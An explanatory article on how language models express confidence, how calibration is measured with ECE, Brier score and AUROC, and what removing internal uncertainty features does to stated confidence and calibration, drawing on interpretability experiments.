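# Removing a language model's internal uncertainty features: effects on stated confidence and on calibration

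## What is a language model's confidence, and what would it mean to remove its uncertainty?

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. Its confidence is how certain it is of an answer. Users can see some of that certainty in a phrase such as "I think" or a percentage, but some exists only as numbers inside the program. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that are stronger when a model is unsure, and they can switch such a pattern off while the model runs. The model may then sound more certain. More seriously, its certainty may also stop matching how often it is right.

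### Where confidence shows

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, sort the ways of measuring a model's uncertainty into five kinds: token probabilities, internal states, disagreement among repeated answers, numbers the model states, and hedging words. Abstention, where the model declines to answer, is a sixth. You can apply all six to one question, such as "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" The right answer is Port Vila, and a tempting wrong one is Luganville, the country's second-largest town. The results in the last column are invented but plausible.

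| Readout | How a researcher obtains it | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read the answer's probability from the model's output distribution | 0.73 for Port Vila |
| Hedging words | Judge the wording of the reply | "The capital is Port Vila", no hedge |
| Reported score | Ask for a percentage | 95% |
| Abstention | Let the model pass, with a penalty for wrong answers | The model passes |
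| Agreement among samples | Ask ten times with some randomness and count | Port Vila seven times, Luganville three |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict correctness from internal activity | 0.65 |

Real models' stated confidence can conflict with their choices in this way. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Under that rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was 90% sure should never pass. On the questions where their stated confidence was 90 or higher, the models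 passed 26.8% of the time.

The number a model states is often the least informative measure of its confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its trivia answers but got 57.2% right. Its stated scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.554 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The entropy of its first output token, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, reached 0.701 on the same scale, and a probe on the last layer reached 0.805. The model's activity therefore held a good deal of information about correctness that its stated scores did not reflect. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence also averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items.

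Answer probability is one readout of confidence among several, and nothing above shows that it is the true confidence and the others mere reports of it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four readouts across 23 open models on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the option letter matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among samples, hedging words, and stated numbers. Tao and colleagues had earlier tested 80 models and found that hedging words did better than token probabilities. The results probably differ partly because Tao and colleagues averaged over every token of a worked response, rather than using the probability of one letter. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options and averaged over the tokens of the answer, they also found that hedging words did better. *Same Answer, Different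 Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that the signal that looks better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that an intervention "raised the model's confidence" therefore means little without specifying the readout.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

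A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, and a negative value means underconfidence. A model can have zero overconfidence on average and still be badly calibrated if it is too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. Researchers summarise calibration error with expected calibration error (ECE), discrimination with AUROC (the scale from chance to perfect in the Gemma results), and a combination of the two with the Brier score.

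A model can therefore sound surer without being worse calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models guess a person's age at death from sex and minimum age, then state the chance that the guess would fall within a given number of years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. On average, the models stated 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%, and 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the true figure was 9.6%.

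Suppose an intervention added 11.5 points to every stated score without changing the guesses. The average gap between confidence and accuracy would close on the easy version but grow from 24.6 to 36.1 points on the hard version. We therefore can't tell whether a rise in confidence helps or hurts without comparing confidence with accuracy.

### How well current models' confidence tracks accuracy

The idea that language models can partly predict whether their answers are right goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. When the researchers showed the model one of its own answers, the probability it gave to "True" helped to distinguish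 right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their answer would be correct. After training on trivia, these predictions discriminated well on new trivia questions (0.864) but poorly on a passage-completion test (0.606), and they were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported a side result that bears directly on ablation. Models further trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening all their output probabilities with a single temperature setting largely corrected this. Flattening keeps the options in the same order, so the training had mostly distorted the level of confidence and left the underlying information intact.

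Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that models of the 2024–25 generation stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On the life-expectancy task, models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The more recent *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place on the quality of its stated confidence, and it was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25% confidence.

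Models still make large errors when estimating their chances on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It gave the 87 valid ones an average chance of 0.617 but solved nine, or 0.103. Choosing problems for their high ratings favours overestimates, so the gap may be wider than it would be on problems chosen another way. The ratings were still useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70.

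Calibration has improved to a limited extent on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert questions selected because earlier models failed them. Calibration errors exceeded 80% when the benchmark first appeared, and they now range from 20% to 51% among the five highest-scoring entries that list one. An ablation that pushes models towards overconfidence would therefore start from a different point in different models, since some are already very overconfident and a few are underconfident.

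### Features, and what it means to remove one

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, the model carries a long vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get the output probabilities.

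A feature is a direction or unit in a language model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable property of the text or of the model's own state. An uncertainty feature is more active when the model is unsure, by the researchers' chosen measure. The choice of measure matters because a feature that tracks hedging words may not track wrong answers.

Individual numbers in the residual stream seldom have an obvious meaning, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few active features from a list of many thousands:

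x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the current strength of that feature (zero for most features), and b is a constant. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation, not just the activity at one point. Both sums are approximations that leave a remainder. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier or regression that estimates a quantity, such as the chance of being correct, from the activity without changing the model.

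Ablation removes a feature's or component's contribution during a run by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on another input. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount of a direction, so it can push the activity further than it would ever go by itself.

In a toy version of the Vanuatu question, suppose the model is about to begin its reply with "Port", "Lugan" or "Perhaps", with scores of 2, 1 and 2. An uncertainty feature with strength 2 adds one point per unit to "Perhaps", which accounts for its whole score, and adds nothing to the two town names. The probabilities are about 42%, 16% and 42%. Setting the feature to zero lowers the score of "Perhaps" to 0 and changes the probabilities to roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The model is now much less likely to hedge, but the odds between the two towns are still 73 to 27 in favour of Port Vila.

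If the feature also supplies the single point behind "Lugan", zeroing it removes that point too, and the odds between the towns move to 88 to 12. The ablation then raises the answer's probability as well as making the tone more confident. The effect on calibration depends on how often the model is right in such cases. If it is right 73% of the time, the ablation has made it overconfident, and if it is right 88% of the time, the ablation has corrected its confidence. In a real network, later layers also process the altered vector, so the feature's direction alone is not enough to predict the result.

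### Two questions about an ablation

Researchers who remove a model's uncertainty features therefore need to test whether ablation raises confidence, and in which readouts, and separately whether confidence then tracks accuracy less well. A rise in confidence does not by itself show that calibration has worsened. Ablation may also change the model's answers, so researchers have to measure accuracy again afterwards.

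Removing a model's uncertainty can harm its calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and gets 45 of the first half and 30 of the second half right. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If an ablation keeps every answer but raises all the scores to 90%, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points. The scores also no longer distinguish the more reliable half from the less reliable half, and no uniform correction of the scores can restore that distinction.

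People act on these signals, even those that are only a matter of wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed participants obscure capital-city questions with just the opening of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on replies that expressed certainty, and nearly 90% relied on plain statements with no marker of confidence. When the reply was hedged, about 90% chose to look up the answer. An ablation that only deleted "perhaps" would therefore lead most people to accept an answer they would otherwise have checked, even though it was no more likely to be right. Another version of the experiment ran for 50 rounds and told participants after each one how their decision had turned out. Five of the first 20 rounds contained confident wrong answers, and participants' scores stayed lower even in the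 later rounds, when the wording was reliable again.

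## How can one tell whether calibration changed, or only the level of confidence?

An ablation that raises confidence may shift the scores in a way that a correction can undo, or it may permanently erase the difference in scores between more and less reliable answers. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common summary metric, does not distinguish between these changes.

### Four measures on one example

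Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of them and gets 45 right. It states 0.3 on the other 50 and gets 15 right.

A reliability diagram groups answers with similar confidence and plots each group as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Both groups in the example lie on the diagonal. The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, since a point far from the diagonal matters little if it represents only three answers.

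ECE turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the groups, or bins. There are n answers in all and n_b in bin b. In the example, ECE is 0.

The Brier score works on single answers. If c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier = average of (c − y)²

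In the 0.9 group, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.09. The 0.3 group averages 0.21, so the overall Brier score is 0.15. The Brier score is proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

To compute AUROC, take one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

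AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

The model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in 750. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 1,950 / 2,400, or 0.81.

### What the Brier score contains

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, but some algebra separates them. In a group that states confidence p and is right a fraction q of the time, the average squared error is

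q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The term q(1 − q) would remain even if the model stated exactly q. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries the derivation through to the standard three-part form. With w for each group's share of the answers and ȳ for overall accuracy, it is

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

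or reliability − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from overall accuracy, and higher is better. It equals the variance that the scores would have if the model stated each group's true accuracy. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are right. It equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy, so it serves as a benchmark. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, a forecast beats that benchmark only if its resolution exceeds its reliability.

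For the example, the three parts are 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

### Three possible ablations

The table gives three possible outcomes of an ablation that changes a model's stated confidence but none of its answers. "Relabelling" in the last column means replacing each stated confidence score with the accuracy of the answers given that score.

| | Stated confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC | Brier after relabelling |
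|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| A | 0.95 and 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.231 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.9 for all | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

In case A the model has become badly overconfident, mostly on the weak group, where it states 0.7 and is right 30% of the time. But its two scores still separate the same two groups. A user who learned to read 0.95 as 0.9 and 0.7 as 0.3 would recover the original model's confidence scores.

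Case B's ECE is only somewhat worse than A's, but in B the stated confidence no longer differs between the groups. The best relabelling replaces every 0.9 with 0.6, which removes the overconfidence but still leaves a Brier score of 0.24.

Case C is the misleading one. ECE is 0, the single point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, and average confidence is 0.6, the same as before the ablation. Researchers who reported only accuracy, average confidence and ECE would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the confidence scores are now useless for picking out errors.

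Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, produced case C on purpose. They took an image classifier that was right 85.14% of the time and replaced its confidence in every prediction with one constant, its accuracy on a separate set of images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling, a legitimate correction, lowered it only to 0.026. The Brier score over all the image classes worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, partly because they spread the leftover probability evenly over the other classes. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score next to ECE. Switching to another pure calibration measure wouldn't help, because *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that under all previously known measures, a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a lower calibration error than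 one who tells the truth.

### The recalibration test

The last column of the table suggests a general test. A recalibration map is a rule g that replaces each confidence score with another, in the same way for every answer. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that any proper score splits into a part that the best such map removes and a part that it can't. For the Brier score:

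removable error = Brier(c) − min_g Brier(g(c))

remaining error = min_g Brier(g(c))

The removable error is the reliability term, and the remaining error is base-rate uncertainty minus resolution. For an ablation, the test has four steps:

1. Run the original model and the ablated model on the same questions, and record the confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. Split the questions into two halves, and use one half to fit a separate map for each model.
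3. Apply the maps to the other half and compute both Brier scores.
4. Compare what remains. If the ablated model's remaining error matches the original's, the ablation changed only the level of confidence. If it is higher, the scores have lost information about which answers are right.

Real ablations will probably both shift confidence in ways that relabelling can correct and lose information that it can't restore. Suppose an ablation raises 20 of the 50 doubtful answers from 0.3 to 0.9, chosen without regard to whether they are right, and leaves the rest alone. The 0.9 group now has 70 answers, 51 of them right. The Brier score rises by 0.072, from 0.15 to 0.222. The best relabelling of the confidence levels brings it down to only 0.201, removing about 0.021 of the rise and leaving 0.051. ECE is only 0.12, about half its value in case A, where no information was lost.

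The estimate of removable error depends on the choice of map. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing map, histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, and temperature scaling adjusts a single number. A flexible map picks up noise when there are few questions, while a rigid one leaves some repairable error. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that a map fitted on separate data can only understate the removable error on average, so either problem makes damage look more permanent than it is. It's therefore worth trying more than one map and also checking AUROC.

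AUROC can mislead in the opposite case, where an ablation reverses the order of the confidence scores. If the model stated 0.5 on its strong group and 0.8 on its weak one, AUROC would fall to 0.19. The scores would still distinguish the two groups, so a recalibration map that can reverse the order would bring the Brier score back to 0.15. Isotonic regression couldn't do this, because its maps can't decrease.

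If the test shows a lasting loss, that loss applies only to the readout the researcher scored. For example, if the model states 0.9 confidence for every answer, a probe on its internal activity may still separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Which corrections keep the order

AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher score. A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the scores, including ties, so it can't change AUROC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this pair by pair, and adds that a map with flat stretches can change AUROC by creating new ties. Histogram binning creates such ties because it gives every score in a bin the same new value. An increasing map can, however, raise or lower the Brier score substantially.

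Temperature scaling divides a model's scores for the options by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The option with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With three or more options, however, the order of the questions from least to most confident can change, so temperature scaling isn't quite an increasing map.

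Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three options:

| | Scores for the options | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Question 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

On question 1, the top answer has two moderately weak alternatives. On question 2, it has one very close alternative and one distant one. Flattening the distribution raises the probability of both alternatives on question 1, but on question 2 the close alternative can gain little and the distant one remains unlikely. The model is therefore more confident on question 1 at the normal temperature and more confident on question 2 at the higher one. This reversal can't happen with only two options, because the top probability then depends only on the gap between their scores.

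An ablation that acts like a change of temperature could shift the AUROC of the answer probability slightly by swapping the ranks of some answers. It would not destroy any information, since multiplying the scores by the temperature would restore the original probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, because they require closely matched scores, and in their image experiments temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly changed how well confidence ranked the predictions. A large fall in AUROC would therefore probably need another explanation. Researchers can also avoid the problem by ranking answers by the top score, or by the gap between the top two scores, before the scores are converted to probabilities. Neither ranking depends on temperature, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes.

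### When the answers change too

So far, the ablation has not changed the model's answers. If it also disturbs the model's recall, all three measures can get worse even though the stated scores stay the same. Suppose the scores remain at 0.9 and 0.3, but the 0.9 group now gets 35 answers right instead of 45. ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.23, and AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.70. Relabelling only brings the Brier score down to 0.21.

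Researchers can hold accuracy constant by fixing the answers first and ablating the features only while the model reports its confidence, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did in *Wired for Overconfidence*. The original model answers the question, and the researcher puts that answer into a new prompt for the ablated model to rate. Any difference in ECE, Brier score or AUROC then comes from the confidence. For answer probabilities, the researcher can keep the original model's answer and measure the probability that the ablated model gives it.

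Holding the answers constant isolates the effect on confidence, but users of the ablated model would get its new answers. Researchers who want to know whether the model has become less trustworthy need to score it on those answers too. They can then have the unablated model rate the new answers, which shows how much of the harm comes from worse answers alone.

### Small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so random gaps in opposite directions add up when they should cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets a positive ECE, a problem that matters most in small experiments.

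If the real accuracies of the model in the example are 90% and 30%, its true calibration error is zero. But a fresh set of 100 questions will seldom contain exactly 45 and 15 right answers, so the expected ECE is about 0.04. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10. On 5,000 questions, the two-group model's ECE would fall to about 0.006.

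The bias also distorts comparisons before and after an ablation. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) showed with simulated models that the bias is larger for better-calibrated models. In case A, the true ECE rises by 0.225. On fresh sets of 100 questions, the measured rise would average about 0.18, because the bias inflates the "before" figure by about 0.04 and barely changes the "after" figure. An ablation that harms a well-calibrated model will therefore tend to seem less harmful than it is. Raw ECE also can't be used to compare two ablations tested on different numbers of questions.

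Several alternatives reduce the bias:

- *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an estimate of the bias from the binned figure. The result can come out slightly negative.
- *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) uses equally filled bins and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each one to the next. Its average bias was about a third lower than that of a debiased estimator.
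- SmoothECE replaces bins with a moving average. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applied it to language models with a fixed width of 0.05, so that the results would be comparable with ordinary ECE.
- V-ECE, the estimator of Berta and colleagues, measures the error that a recalibration map removes on held-out data, much like the test above.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that the true calibration error was known. Most methods that fitted and scored on the same data overestimated ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. But plain ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin was about as accurate as the default V-ECE on these problems. The classifiers used tabular data and were mostly well calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.012, so the ranking may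 not carry over to language models whose errors are ten or twenty times larger. The upward bias also matters less when errors are that large.

V-ECE can also split calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. ECE alone can stay the same when a model goes from underconfident to overconfident. For example, a model that stated 0.8 and 0.2 on the two groups before an ablation and 1.0 and 0.4 afterwards would have an ECE of 0.10 both times.

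The Brier score is calculated without bins, and comparing scores on the same questions is fairly precise. With 100 questions, the difference of 0.09 between the original model and case C has a standard error of about 0.023. Detecting a much smaller difference would take many more questions.

### Scoring hedging words

To apply these formulas to phrases like "I think" or "possibly", researchers have to turn them into numbers and then choose what to compare the numbers with.

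Researchers can measure stated confidence numerically by having another model judge how uncertain a reply sounds, as Tao and colleagues did with Llama 4 Maverick, or by giving the tested model a fixed set of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Likely" (0.6 to 0.7) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Fixed phrases make scoring easy, but they measure how a model chooses from a list, which an ablation might affect differently from hedging in ordinary replies.

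Once hedging has a numerical score, a researcher can compare it with accuracy and compute ECE, Brier score and AUROC. But using a judge model to assign the scores can distort the result. Tao and colleagues found that small models' hedging seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones surprisingly well. These models often ignored the instructions, the judge rated those replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. An ablation that damages a model's ability to follow instructions could spuriously raise its AUROC in the same way, so researchers should count malformed replies separately.

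The alternative is to compare hedging with the model's own consistency. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample K further replies to the same question and have a judge model check whether each one contradicts the original sentence:

consistency = 1 − (contradicting replies / K)

If three of ten further replies contradict "The capital is Port Vila", the consistency is 0.7. A measure called cMFG compares this consistency with how decisive the sentence would sound to a person. A flat assertion scores worse with a consistency of 0.7 than with a consistency of 1.

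A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still follow a regular pattern. To allow for that, Liu and Cohan average the consistency of all the sentences in which a model uses a given phrase, which they call the phrase's marker internal confidence. They computed it for 13 models on 11 datasets. A phrase's average predicted the consistency of new sentences from the same dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, and of sentences from other datasets with an error of 0.12 to 0.29. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that regularity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ablation that removed every hedge would also remove that contrast, which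 is the most stable information in the wording.

Judging an ablation by consistency can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by accuracy. A model that names Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu in all ten samples, without a hedge, is perfectly faithful because its stated confidence matches its consistency, but its answer is wrong. If an ablation removes hedges but leaves the sampled answers as varied as before, faithfulness falls because the words no longer match the model's behaviour. If it also makes the samples agree with one another, faithfulness can hold steady or even improve while the model grows more overconfident, which only a comparison with the correct answers would reveal.

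## Does a model compute its confidence together with the answer or separately?

If a language model computes its answer and its confidence in a single process, removing its uncertainty features should also damage its answers. If it computes confidence in a separate step, removing those features could change its confidence without changing the answer. The second case is more worrying for calibration, because confidence could rise while accuracy stayed the same. Experiments have found evidence for both arrangements, but they measured different kinds of confidence.

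### First-order and second-order accounts

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence in people and animals. In a first-order account, the signal that drives a choice also determines confidence in it. In a second-order account, another process evaluates the choice, partly using other information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence reflects the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. On a second-order account, it reflects the model's evaluation of how well the finished answer fits the question.

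Suppose a model gives Luganville a probability of 55% and Port Vila 45%, and answers that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu. A purely first-order model would be 55% confident. It could not rate Port Vila as more likely, because then it would have chosen Port Vila. A second-order model could write "Luganville", compare the finished answer with the question, and conclude that Port Vila was more likely. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this with human memory, since people who can't recall a name often recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

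They also argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because the answer it chose always has the highest probability. This is slightly overstated, because a model that gives its best answer a probability of 30% could infer that the answer is probably wrong without evaluating it again, even though no particular alternative would be more probable.

### Evidence that answers and confidence share machinery

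In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts of a model that find an answer also determine its confidence. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of questions, most of which require recalling facts. Following Kadavath and colleagues, they measured confidence with a probe for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were right, using the model's last-layer activity at the end of the question, before it began to answer.

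Their first test was causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on the same question:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the question normally.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers replace the tokens that name the subject, such as "Terence Blanchard", with zeros, so the model can't tell whom the question is about.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but copy the clean activity back into one location.

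A location matters for answering if restoring it brings back the probability of the correct answer, m. It matters for confidence if restoring it brings back the probe's output, p. If the same locations do both, m and p should recover by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, and the probe's output is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.3 in the corrupted run. If restoring one location raises the probe's output to 0.6, confidence has recovered halfway. The equation predicts that the correct answer's probability has also recovered halfway, to 0.45.

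The prediction fitted well, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.6 in most cases. Teplica and colleagues shuffled the locations at random to see how well the equation would fit by chance, and the real fit was significantly better in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question. One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's output but made the correct answer, Google, less likely.

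The second test was zero-ablation. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The researchers set the output of one such part to zero and tested whether the loss of accuracy matched the size of the change in the probe's average output:

m_clean − m_ablated = |p_ablated − p_clean|

This equation fitted less well. Teplica and colleagues report a median R² of 0.33, although the 38 values in their appendix have a median of about 0.5. The values range from −0.81 to 0.93, and a negative value means that the equation predicted worse than using the average. The fit was still better than with shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

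Removing a single part often barely changes a large model's behavior, so the researchers also removed random sets of parts, giving each part a 20% chance of removal. They then used regression to estimate each part's effect on accuracy and on the probe. The two effects correlated more than chance would predict in 31 of 32 combinations, but one accounted for only 6% to 53% of the variance in the other. The parts that matter for answers therefore overlap only loosely with those that matter for confidence.

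Teplica and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, that accuracy after an ablation equals the probe's average output after the same ablation. The rule fitted better than chance in 27 of 38 combinations. When an ablation made the model less accurate, the probe's estimate often fell too, so by this measure ablations did not generally lower accuracy while leaving confidence high.

This result is less surprising given the readout, a probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe had to draw on signs that the model had found the fact, and the model may not use those signs when it states its confidence. The ablated parts were also large. One MLP can contribute to thousands of features, so ablating it could affect both an uncertainty feature and an answer feature, even if researchers could remove the two separately. Zeroing an early or late MLP can also leave a model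 unable to produce coherent language, as Teplica and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy and the probe's output could then change together for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty.

### Evidence for a separate judgement after the answer

Models also state their confidence after they have answered, and this may involve a different process. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes. The model might work out its confidence only at the end of the prompt, when it has to produce the score, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete and store the result for later.

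Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by changing the model's activations at the newline right after the answer. At that point, this kind of transformer can use only the preceding text and the newline itself, which include the question and answer but not the request for a confidence score. If the change alters the score, the model probably evaluated the answer before the request.

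The researchers first steered the model using a direction they computed by subtracting its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones. They added or subtracted this direction at one token and one layer. Doing this at the newline raised or lowered the reported confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. The effect at the last token before the score peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token after the newline had no effect.

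Patching follows the same logic as causal tracing. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring only the newline's original activity at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. This partial recovery suggests that the answer also affects the score through routes other than the newline.

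The researchers used mean ablation to test whether the model relies on the newline's activity, replacing that activity with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This weakened the model's preference for its original class and sometimes changed its choice. The researchers point out that this average doesn't represent medium confidence. The ablation removes information about the particular answer without pushing confidence in a known direction.

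The activity at the newline might hold only the content of the answer, so the researchers also copied it from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence in a high-confidence answer, and copying in the other direction raised its confidence in a low-confidence answer. Both effects were larger than the disruption from copying between questions with similar confidence.

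Finally, they blocked particular tokens from reading others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Last token reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Last token reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Last token reading the newline | about 21% |
| Newline reading the answer | about 20% |

Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the score. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the direct route from the newline to the score had no effect, probably because the information could still reach the score through the many tokens in between.

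The model's activity at the newline contains information about stated confidence that the answer's probability does not. Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together these accounted for 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activity at the newline accounted for a further 38%. The comparison somewhat favours the newline, since a regression can find more patterns in thousands of activity values than in six numbers, although the researchers tested their predictions on held-out questions.

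The clearest evidence against a first-order account comes from interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and mean ablation there all left stated confidence unchanged. However, the prompt in these experiments already contained the answer. In ordinary use, ablation at that token could change the model's answer, and the model would then evaluate a different one.

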